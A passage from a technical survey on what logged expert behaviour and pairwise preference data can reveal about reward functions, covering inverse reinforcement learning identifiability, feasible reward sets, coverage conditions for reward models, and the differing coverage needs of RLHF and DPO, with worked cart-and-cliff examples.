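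V(s) = r(s, a_s) − log π(a_s | s) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a_s ]

V is the only unknown on the right-hand side. If two candidate value functions differ by at most D in any state, the right-hand sides differ by at most γD, because averaging over next states can't enlarge the gap. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution. The formula for r then gives the reward of every other action.

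Suppose "stay" is the anchor, with known rewards of −0.593 in state 1 and −0.693 in state 2. The equation for state 1 is V(1) = −0.593 + 0.693 + 0.9V(1), so V(1) is 1. Similarly, V(2) is 0. These values give the second reward table.

If the learner wrongly assumes that the reward for staying is also −0.693 in state 1, V(1) becomes 0 and the estimated reward for switching out of state 1 falls from 0.307 to −0.693. The 0.1 error in the anchor causes an error of 1 in this estimate because it recurs at every step and adds up to 0.1/(1 − γ). The learner would also predict 50% instead of 71% for the broken switch.

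Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about fitting the observed policy, because some reward reproduces it exactly whatever values the learner assigns to the anchors. But Rawat and Rust's warning applies to predictions in a changed environment, where the anchor values are factual claims that can't be tested using the log.

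### Predictions that don't need the reward

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits. The simplest case is adding a known amount to the reward for an action while the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. If two rewards differ by a shaping term, they still differ by that term after the same amount is added to both, so they still produce the same policy. For example, subtracting 1 from the reward for switching reduces switching to 27% in both states under either reward in the table. The change must be known in units of reward. Halving an unknown penalty for switching would not qualify, because the size of that change depends on which reward is right.

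Changes to the transitions need a test. Suppose the learner has observed two experts and wants to predict a third in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the first two predicts the same policy for the third if and only if

rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − S

Here M₁₂ is the two-expert matrix, and M₁₂₃ is the three-expert matrix, which adds equations that match the first expert to the third. The equality means that records of the third expert would not narrow the set of rewards further. If the equality fails, at least one reward that fits both observed experts leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

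The firm with random productivity passes this test. Without the three features, experts at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 determine how the firm would invest at a volatility of 0.6, even though they don't determine its reward. Rolland and colleagues found the same in a grid world where wind from one of four directions pushes the agent an extra step each turn. The wind is exogenous, so no number of experts can identify the reward. Further experts added nothing after four with different wind patterns, and the learner could then compute the optimal policy for any other distribution of wind directions.

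Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) also found important classes of predictions that hold even when the reward is undetermined. An analyst who needs only one prediction can therefore test it directly and may not need an anchor or a state-only assumption. If a new environment fails the test, the analyst needs records of an expert under different conditions or outside knowledge of some of the rewards.

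## What can be inferred about rewards where the expert never went?

The identification results for experts who randomize assume that the log shows the expert's choices in every state. Real logs rarely do, and those of competent experts cover especially few states. A good driver stays away from cliff edges, so a record of good driving contains no falls. The learner therefore has the least evidence about the actions whose penalties it most needs to know, and more records from the same driver mostly add more safe driving.

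### A cliff edge that nobody approaches

Suppose the delivery cart comes to a junction where a road leads to the depot and a track leads to the edge of a cliff. The cart earns 1 at the depot and an unknown amount x at the edge. In 1,000 recorded trips, an expert driver always took the road. If the driver is optimal, the log implies only that x ≤ 1. The value of x could be 0 because there is nothing to deliver at the edge, or −1,000 because the cart would fall. Both values are consistent with every recorded trip, and a million more trips along the road would not show which is correct.

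The difference between a dead end and a fall matters when the options change. Suppose an icy shortcut opens. It gets the cart to the depot early, which earns 2, but on 1 trip in 100 the cart slides to the edge. If x is the reward at the edge, the shortcut's expected reward is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01x, which is 1.98 if the edge is a dead end (x = 0) and −8.02 if it is a fall (x = −1000). The shortcut is better than the road in the first case and much worse in the second.

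If we assume a model of how the driver makes mistakes, the absence of trips along the edge becomes evidence about its reward. In the entropy model with entropy weight λ = 1, a driver would choose a dead end on about 27% of trips, so 1,000 trips without a detour rule it out. With 95% confidence, the edge is at least 5.8 worse than the depot. But this bound is proportional to λ, so with λ = 0.1 it falls to 0.58, and a dead end is consistent with the log again. λ can't be inferred from the log, because multiplying λ and all rewards by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. Even if λ is known, there is no upper limit on how bad the edge could be.

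### The set of rewards that fit

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that learners estimate this whole set before choosing a single reward from it. Their definition requires the policy to be optimal in every state at every step, so the set depends on whether the driver would brake, reverse or drive on at the cliff edge, which the log doesn't record.

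Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that no learner can recover this set from a log that leaves out part of the state space, even with unlimited records. They replace it with the set of rewards under which the expert's policy earns the highest possible expected total from the start. What the driver would do at the edge no longer matters, because the driver never gets there. The new set contains every reward in the old one.

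The revised set still depends on where unrecorded actions lead. Suppose the learner doesn't know whether the track reaches the edge or loops back to the depot, since the log is the same either way. A perverse reward that gives 1 at the edge and 0 at the depot fits the driver's behavior if the track loops back, because both choices then earn nothing. If the track reaches the edge, this reward doesn't fit, because the driver has been choosing the lower reward.

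Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound the feasible set with two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that fit in every environment consistent with the log, and the outer set contains those that fit in at least one. They prove that these are the tightest bounds a learner can obtain from such data.

In the example, let t be an immediate bonus for taking the track, D the reward at the depot, and q the unknown probability that the track leads to the edge. Taking the track instead of the road changes the total by t + q(x − D). The driver's loss is this amount if positive, and zero otherwise. The extreme cases are q = 0 and q = 1.

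| Candidate reward | t | D | x | Loss if track loops back | Loss if track reaches edge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly edge | 0 | 1 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | Inner set |
| Useless edge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inner set |
| Edge is the prize | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Outer set only |
| Tempting track, deadly edge | 1 | 1 | −1,000 | 1 | 0 | Outer set only |
| Tempting track, edge as good as depot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Excluded |

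A map that showed the track ending at the edge would rule out the third reward and confirm that the fourth fits, without anyone driving there. It would not distinguish between the first two, which fit wherever the track leads.

### Why expert actions alone explain so little

Under the fourth reward, the driver resists a tempting track because of the danger at its end. The inner set can't contain this reward, even though it is a natural explanation of careful driving. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the only log comes from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, every reward in the inner set gives that action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an unrecorded action might lead to the same place as the expert's, in which case only the immediate rewards differ.

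The rewards that are certain to fit are therefore not much more useful than a copy of the expert's policy. We can always construct one by assigning 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others.

Knowing where other actions lead removes this restriction. If the learner knows where an alternative action leads, and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action, the inner set includes reward functions under which the alternative has a higher immediate reward. Lazzati and colleagues therefore add a second log, from a behavior policy that may explore more than the expert. They assume that this policy sometimes takes the expert's action in every state the expert visits. The second log doesn't have to record rewards.

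### Testing a candidate on a finite log

Listing all the rewards in a set is impractical, so the algorithms test one candidate at a time. They compute the highest and lowest value that each action could have across the environments consistent with the data. The simpler algorithm, IRLO, treats the recorded transition frequencies as exact, so with few records it may accept a reward that doesn't fit. PIRLO allows for all transition probabilities close enough to those frequencies. With high probability, its inner set contains only rewards that fit, and its outer set contains all of them. PIRLO thus sorts candidates into those that fit, those that don't, and those that can't be classified from the log.

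Without constants and logarithmic factors, IRLO needs about

H³ Z S_max / ε²

trajectories from the behavior policy to estimate both sets to within ε. Here H is the number of steps, Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the policy can produce, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. The log must also be long enough to contain each combination at least once. If a combination occurs in 1 trip in 1,000, seeing it with 95% probability takes about 3,000 trips.

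PIRLO's stronger guarantee adds a term that grows with H⁶ and with 1/ρ, where H is the horizon and ρ is the frequency of the expert's rarest state-action pair in the behavior log. The expert's own log needs to include each of the expert's states only once, because one visit shows which action a deterministic expert takes there.

### Grading rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

The feasible set excludes a reward under which the expert loses 0.01 just as firmly as one under which it loses 100. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure the loss instead:

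C(r) = J\*(r) − J_E(r)

where J\*(r) is the highest expected total under reward r and J_E(r) is the expert's. Rewards with C(r) = 0 form the feasible set, and a learner can accept any reward whose loss is below a chosen threshold Δ.

With a fixed log, even this number may be impossible to estimate. The proof uses two environments that differ only in where one unrecorded action leads. A certain reward has a loss of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, as in the table's third row, so any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate a best-case and a worst-case loss, the smallest and largest values across all environments consistent with the log. In the table, these are the smaller and larger of the two losses. A worst-case loss of zero puts a reward in the inner set, and a best-case loss of zero puts it in the outer set. (The paper prints the inclusion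 the other way round, but its definitions imply this order.)

The method averages the candidate reward over the expert's log to estimate J_E, and uses the behavior log to bound J\*. The behavior policy therefore no longer has to cover the expert's actions. For rewards between −1 and 1, the required numbers of trajectories grow as follows, again without logarithmic factors:

| Rewards to test | Expert trajectories | Behavior trajectories |
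|---|---|---|
| One | H² / ε² | H⁵ / (ε² d_min) |
| All | H³SA / ε² | H⁴S / (ε² d_min) |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and d_min is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair that the behavior policy produces. The behavior log must again be long enough to contain every such pair. If the policy takes the track on 1 trip in 1,000, d_min is at most 0.001 and the bound is large. If it never takes the track, the bound can be smaller, but the gap between the best and worst case remains however many trips the log contains. The bounds apply only to problems with a finite number of states, because the definitions rely on a list of covered state-action pairs.

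A positive threshold lets the learner accept rewards that the inner set excludes. With Δ = 1, the reward with the tempting track and the deadly edge passes even in the worst case, but so does the reward that gives the edge the highest value, because its worst-case loss is also 1. The threshold limits the expert's loss under a reward, which is a poor guide to what might happen if a cart optimized that reward.

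### What estimators return beyond the log

Many methods return a single reward by assuming that the expert randomizes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyzes one such method for rewards that are linear in known features, when the learner has access to the environment's dynamics. It proves that once the number of expert trajectories, n, is large enough, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, even if the expert doesn't visit every state evenly.

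The condition is that the Gram matrix of a regressor computed for each trajectory has a positive smallest eigenvalue. For each feature, the regressor adds up how much each action in the trajectory raised that feature's expected future total, compared with the expert's average choice in that state. Changing the weights along a direction in the matrix's null space doesn't affect the probability of any trajectory.

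In the cliff example, x is the weight on a feature that equals 1 at the edge. With λ = 1 and a probability p of taking the track, the matrix is the single number p(1 − p). If the edge is 10 worse than the depot, p is about 0.000045, and estimating x with a standard error of 1 takes roughly 22,000 trips, of which one, on average, ends at the edge. If the edge is 20 worse, it takes about 485 million trips. The eigenvalue is positive in both cases, so x is identifiable in principle, but the information about x comes from the driver's mistakes, which become rarer as the outcome gets worse.

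Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that all experts of this kind share the same impossible events, because each expert takes every action with positive probability. Changing the reward for an impossible event therefore doesn't change any of these experts' behavior, so no expert log can identify that reward.

For states that are possible but unrecorded, the estimate depends on how the model generalizes. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, train a neural network without estimating transition probabilities. One term of their loss measures how well the network predicts the recorded actions, and the other penalizes violations of the Bellman equation. Given an anchor action with a known reward, the statistical error shrinks as 1/√N for N samples. In simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large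 state space, the method matched or outperformed existing ones. But both terms of the loss are averages over the log, so neither directly corrects the network's output in a state that the log doesn't contain.

A two-stage estimator has the same limitation, but it is easier to see. A classifier first estimates log π from the recorded choices, and repeated regressions then solve the anchor equation for the value function. At the junction, the classifier has no examples of the expert taking the track. If it adds one imaginary trip to the count for each action, the track's estimated probability is 1/1,002 after 1,000 trips and 1/100,002 after 100,000. Its logarithm falls from −6.9 to −11.5. Because the logarithm enters the reward estimate directly, the track looks worse as the log grows, whether it ends at a cliff or a dead end.

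### Whether worse demonstrators help

A careless driver might take the track now and then. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who has several imperfect demonstrators and knows an upper limit on how much each one loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

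A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations if it is close enough to optimal and visits state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators did not. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited 100 state-action pairs between them, and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere. A reward that assigns 0.01 to each of those 100 pairs and zero to all others makes every earlier demonstrator optimal. Under this reward, the new demonstrator would fall short of optimal by 20% of 0.01, or 0.002. If the learner knows that the new demonstrator's shortfall is less than 0.002, it can rule this reward out.

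Kim and colleagues also prove that the learner can find rewards that fit the best policy without seeing a near-optimal demonstrator, as long as each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. The limits must be close to the demonstrators' actual losses, because loose limits rule out too few wrong rewards.

The test environment was a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer detours. In one case, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to 20. In the other, each knew how to use only one portal, different for each demonstrator. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the declared limit was always 0.1. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy loses under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. The comparison method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, fits one reward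 to all the data.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic tasks that use five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the rest. The model scored a correct solution above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that a constant reward would achieve.

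These are good results for demonstrators with complementary skills, since every portal and tool had someone who could use it. The cliff is a different problem, because an upper limit on a demonstrator's loss can never show that a place is dangerous. A reckless driver who always goes to the edge loses 1 − x. If the learner knows that this loss is at most 50, then x is at least −49, which rules out the deadly edge but not the useless one.

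A lower limit on the reckless driver's loss puts an upper limit on x. If the driver is known to lose at least 500, x is at most −499. The compatibility framework of Lazzati and colleagues accepts a range for the expert's loss, and Kim and colleagues let the learner specify that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least some margin. But this information has to come from outside the action log, for example from an accident report.

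### A margin for unvisited actions

Even with several demonstrators, the set of compatible rewards usually contains uninformative ones, such as a constant. As one remedy, Kim and colleagues propose requiring every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best available action by at least a margin δ. They prove that a policy taking such actions a share m of the time then loses at least δm minus the smallest of the demonstrators' declared limits.

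At the junction, the margin requires x ≤ 1 − δ. This bound follows from the choice of δ and would be the same whether the track ended at a cliff, a dead end or a second depot as good as the first. If it ended at such a depot, any positive margin would exclude the true reward. Like pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, the margin can be a sensible way to keep a policy close to recorded behavior, but it reflects a preference for caution, not evidence about the edge.

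The margin δ may also leave the learner less cautious than the user expects. With δ = 1, the learner can still conclude that x = 0 and take the icy shortcut. Only a margin above 99 guarantees that the road looks better. To choose between these margins, someone has to know roughly how bad a fall would be, which is what the learner was trying to infer.

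## What must preference data cover to determine a reward model?

A log of competent driving contains no falls, but a rater can compare a recorded or simulated fall with an ordinary trip and pick the better one. Language model developers rely heavily on such comparisons. Raters choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers train a reward model on these choices to score new responses. How reliable those scores are depends on which pairs of responses the raters compared.

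### Comparisons determine only differences

The formula given earlier for choosing between two returns is the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which also applies to the rewards of two responses. With its consistency parameter set to 1, raters pick the better response 73% of the time whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. Their choices therefore determine the difference between the rewards but not their absolute level.

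Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x changes no choice probability, and the data cannot determine b(x). This is harmless when the model only has to pick the best response to a given prompt, but it matters when rewards must meet an absolute standard. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies a policy that must give a protected group at least a minimum average reward. That minimum has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point of the group's reward. Requiring the policy to beat a reference policy by a set margin avoids the problem, but it is a different requirement.

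If the reward is linear in known features, φᵀw, the regressor of a comparison is the difference between the two feature vectors, Δ = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′). The relevant Gram matrix is therefore

Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ]

A log's feature vectors can pass the ordinary rank test while their differences fail it. Suppose the cart's log contains the (speed, energy) vectors (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). These vectors span the plane, so measured scores would determine both weights. But all their differences are multiples of (1, 1), so comparisons determine only the sum of the weights. The weights (3, −1) and (1, 1) predict the same choice for every pair in the log, but they give the hill climb (1, 4) scores of −1 and 5.

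Comparisons with an obvious answer add little information, as do the trips of a driver who almost never takes the track to the cliff. Raters will pick the depot over the cliff edge almost every time, which shows that the fall is much worse, but not whether it is worse by 20 or by 1,000.

### Two pairs with no link between them

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. Many raters compare A with B, and many compare C with D. In each pair, 73% prefer the first. Both gaps are then about 1, so the rewards are

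A = 1, B = 0, C = c + 1, D = c

for some unknown c. If c is 5, C is the best response and A is worse than D. If c is −5, A is the best and C is worse than B. More ratings of the same two pairs would measure the gaps more precisely and leave c as free as before.

With one indicator feature per response, comparing A with B and C with D gives the differences (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), so the Gram matrix has rank 2. Adding the same constant to all four rewards doesn't change the preferences, so determining the rewards up to that constant requires rank 3. Comparing B with C adds (0, 1, −1, 0), which raises the rank to 3. If 73% of raters prefer B to C, then c, the shift of C and D relative to A and B, is −2, and the four rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −2. In general, the comparisons determine all the reward gaps if and only if they connect every response to every other, directly or through a chain.

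If only a few ratings link the original pairs, they give a poor estimate of the reward gap between them. With 1,000 ratings of each original pair and only 10 of B against C, the standard error is about 0.07 for the gap within each pair but about 0.7 for the gap between B and C. More generally, Latham and Moharrami point out that a reference policy that gives every response some probability can still produce a Gram matrix with very small eigenvalues.

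Without the cross-comparison, a reward model fitted with a slight penalty on large weights would score A and C at 0.5 and B and D at −0.5. The tie between A and C comes entirely from the penalty.

### Coverage relative to a baseline

A learner that only wants a good policy may not need every gap. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt single-policy concentrability to comparisons. For a candidate reward r and true reward r\*, let

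e(τ, τ′) = (r\*(τ) − r\*(τ′)) − (r(τ) − r(τ′))

be the error in the predicted difference between two trajectories. Their coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates r, of

E[e(τ, τ′)] with τ from the target policy and τ′ from a baseline, divided by √E[e(τ, τ′)²] over the logged pairs

or zero if this is negative. It measures how much an error that looks small on the log can grow when the learner evaluates the target policy.

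The baseline is necessary because the log contains no information about the level of the reward. A candidate that adds 100 to every trajectory's reward fits the choices perfectly. Without a baseline, its error would be 100 on the target policy and zero on the log, so the ratio would be infinite even for a policy that the log covers thoroughly. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels the 100.

The method of Zhan and colleagues keeps every reward function that explains the choices almost as well as the best-fitting one, then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline. If the target policy is the baseline itself, the coefficient is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend that the baseline be the policy that generated one side of the logged pairs.

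For linear rewards, the coefficient is at most the square root of vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where v is the target's mean feature vector minus the baseline's. This is the directional measure from offline reinforcement learning with differences in place of features. The table gives vᵀΣ⁻¹v for the four responses, with a baseline that picks each one a quarter of the time and equal numbers of ratings for each pair. (Where Σ has no inverse, the pseudoinverse replaces it, as before.)

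| Target policy | A–B and C–D only | With B–C added |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Infinite | 2.6 |
| Always C | Infinite | 1.1 |
| A or C with equal probability | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Without the cross-comparison, the learner can't determine whether A or C is better, but it can still improve on the baseline. Choosing A or C at random beats the baseline by 0.5 for every value of c. If c is unbounded, the pessimistic method also selects this policy, because any other division of probability between the two pairs has no limit on how much it could lose.

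The error bound also contains a factor that grows as the most predictable answers get closer to certain. This factor is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the choice curve over the range of possible reward gaps. It is about 5 for gaps up to 1 and about 22,000 for gaps up to 10.

### Separate coverage for rewards and transitions

In a sequential problem, ratings show how good a trip is but not which actions lead to it. Even if raters agree that sliding to the cliff edge is terrible, the learner must still know how often the icy shortcut ends there. When the transitions are unknown, Zhan and colleagues' bound therefore has a second term with its own coverage coefficient, which compares the target policy's states and actions with those in the log.

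For linear models, each kind of coverage has its own Gram matrix. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) requires one matrix of differences between whole-trajectory features, for the rewards, and one matrix of features at each step, for the transitions. Data can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a thousand unrated trips down the shortcut would establish where it leads but add no information about how bad the edge is.

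### One judgment for a whole trajectory

A reward model must also divide a trajectory's overall rating among its steps. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and the log contains only the trajectories left–right and right–left, equally often. Each action appears in half of the records at each step, so no policy has a per-step concentrability above 2. If left earns 1 each time and right earns 0, both trajectories earn 1 and raters are indifferent. The same is true if right earns 1 and left earns 0. Even unlimited comparisons of these two trajectories can't show whether the agent should always go left or always go right.

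Zhan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur at any per-step concentrability above 1, leaving the learner with a constant loss no matter how many comparisons it has. A guarantee for unrestricted data must instead use the concentrability of whole trajectories, which can be as large as the per-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. With a per-step value of 2 and 20 steps, that is about a million.

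*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that per-step coverage is enough under narrower conditions. All trajectories must come from one behavior policy that chooses each action from the current state alone, and the objective must be a sum of step rewards. The classes of rewards and values must also satisfy realizability and Bellman completeness. In the left–right example, such a policy would also produce left–left and right–right, and comparing those two would resolve the ambiguity.

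When each trajectory has a numerical label for its total reward, the loss is at most of order

H² √(C/n)

for H steps, n trajectories and per-step concentrability C. Ren and Xie prove a lower bound that grows in the same way with H and n. Reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories at constant coverage, whereas the known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε². The extra factor of H comes purely from merging the rewards into one number, since the hard case has known, deterministic transitions and only two actions. Pairwise preferences give the same leading growth in the upper bound, multiplied by constants that depend on the choice model.

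This result assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. If a trajectory instead succeeds only when every step succeeds, almost all trajectories are labeled failures, and the label doesn't show which step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that any learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps, even with a concentrability of at most 2. For 20 steps, a learner needs at least 262,000 trajectories to guarantee an expected loss below 1/8.

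### Where direct preference optimization can go wrong

Language-model developers use comparison logs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they first fit a reward model and then let the language model generate responses, score them with the reward model and adjust toward higher scores. A penalty keeps the new policy π close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this training. The objective is

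J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a response drawn from π, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over such responses.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. The policy that maximizes J satisfies

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Developers can therefore insert this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit π directly to the logged choices, without generating any text.

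Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that RLHF and DPO need different coverage, although the two are often described as equivalent. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and raters are indifferent between the first two. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities, so a policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 fits the preference data as well as the reference policy does. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards is harmless in a reward model, but in DPO the same freedom lets probability move to a response that nobody has rated.

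Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the offset is zero and the implied rewards of the recorded responses are nearly right. If β is 1 and both implied rewards are too low by 0.05, the first two responses have probabilities of about 0.476 each, and the third has the remaining 0.049. The third response's reference probability is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

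DPO needs global coverage to exclude such failures, meaning that π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) stays below some constant for every possible policy. This constant is at least the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. RLHF needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. In both cases, the loss is at most of order C√ε, where C is the relevant coverage constant and ε is the mean squared error of the reward on responses from the reference policy.

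The result for RLHF rests on the assumption that the reward model's scores never exceed some limit R′ in size, even for unrated responses. Without it, the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, and RLHF would fail in the same way. With it, the trained policy must do at least as well as the reference under the learned reward, so

β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ E[r̂] under π − E[r̂] under π_ref ≤ 2R′

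and the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues defend the assumption on the ground that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO has no comparable limit, because its implied reward is a logarithm that can grow without bound.

But a limit on the KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage. A policy with a divergence of only 2 can give half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces 0.46% of the time, a ratio of about 109. The theorem also assumes that the logged responses came from the reference policy, but developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

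Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the DPO failure of Song and colleagues relies on events whose probability approaches zero. They give a less extreme case with three options, rewards between 0 and 1, and a bounded KL divergence. The log covers the best option well but contains a poor option only once. If the true reward gap were 1, a rater would still pick the worse option 27% of the time, and one such choice can mislead the learner. In this case, DPO and several of its variants lose more than 0.15 in reward with a probability of at least about 10%. Thin coverage is therefore enough to cause the failure, even when the learned model stays close to the initial one.

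### What the experiments measured

Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, fits the logged comparisons as DPO does, but it also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to limit the KL divergence. It needs no ratings of these responses. They trained two sizes of the Pythia language model to write summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge:

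| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. In the summary task, HyPO still had a lower win rate than full RLHF.

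These gains support the claims that DPO drifts too far from the reference and that sampled text can limit this drift. They are weaker evidence for the coverage theorem, because the experiments didn't vary how well the comparisons covered the responses.

RLHF and DPO differ in more than coverage. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare them assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. The two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the best policy. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and the reverse holds if only the reward model is too limited.

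With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the first token's reward. A reward model can use this sparsity, so its squared error is of order k log(d)/n for n comparisons, while DPO's is of order d/n. Ignoring constants, these are 69/n and 1,000/n for k = 10 and d = 1,000. DPO's error is larger because the first token's probability must reflect both its immediate reward and the value of what may follow, and that value can depend on every feature.

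### New responses with new ratings

In RLHF as Song and colleagues analyze it, the language model generates new text during training, but the reward model scores that text instead of human raters. Training on these scored samples controls what the policy generates but adds no information about what people prefer. In the four-response example, the model could generate A and C a million times without learning c.

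New ratings add information, and each round can make the next more useful. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of DPO that repeatedly samples pairs from its current policy, collects fresh preferences and updates. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one. Its responses then cover the relevant feature directions better, so the next batch gives a more accurate estimate. For linear features, reaching an error of ε takes about C log(1/ε) comparisons in total, where C measures how poorly the starting policy can cover the target. Any method restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

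Pairs chosen for their coverage can do better still. The same paper describes a sampler that spreads comparisons across feature directions before training starts. It converges in two rounds, and the number of comparisons it needs no longer depends on C.

### New text is not the same as a new action

Collecting more text for raters is exploration in only a weak sense, because a language model can write a bad summary and a rater can reject it without anyone acting on it. The transitions are also known exactly, because each new token is added to the text so far. The log therefore has to cover only the rewards. If the output runs code or controls a machine, however, generating it may have the consequences the learner was trying to avoid.

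For a cart or a patient, getting a new trajectory requires either taking new actions or modeling their effects. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) learn a transition model from the log and ask raters about trajectories simulated in it. Their error bound has one term for transitions and one for rewards. Choosing simulated trajectories near the apparently best policies removes the coverage coefficient from the reward term but not from the transition term. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the method needed about 225 ratings to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Asking about the most informative recorded trajectories took about 642 ratings, and a method that could act in the environment itself took about 75.

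More ratings can't make up for missing transitions. If ε_T is the loss that the log's transition errors would cause even with a known reward, the number of ratings needed for a total loss of ε grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)². For a target loss of ε = 0.10, raising ε_T from 0.02 to 0.08 multiplies the number of ratings needed by 16. Once ε_T reaches 0.10, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of ratings.

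## Which errors remain when every data condition holds?

Rank and coverage conditions describe how well a log spans the recorded variables, assuming a model of how those variables produce rewards or choices. If the model is wrong, a learner can infer the wrong objective even from a log that meets every condition. For example, the class of value functions may lack Bellman completeness, the log may omit something the decision-maker knew, or the learner may misunderstand how the decision-maker chose.

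### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half have mild cases. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered with drug | Untreated | Recovered without drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
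| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

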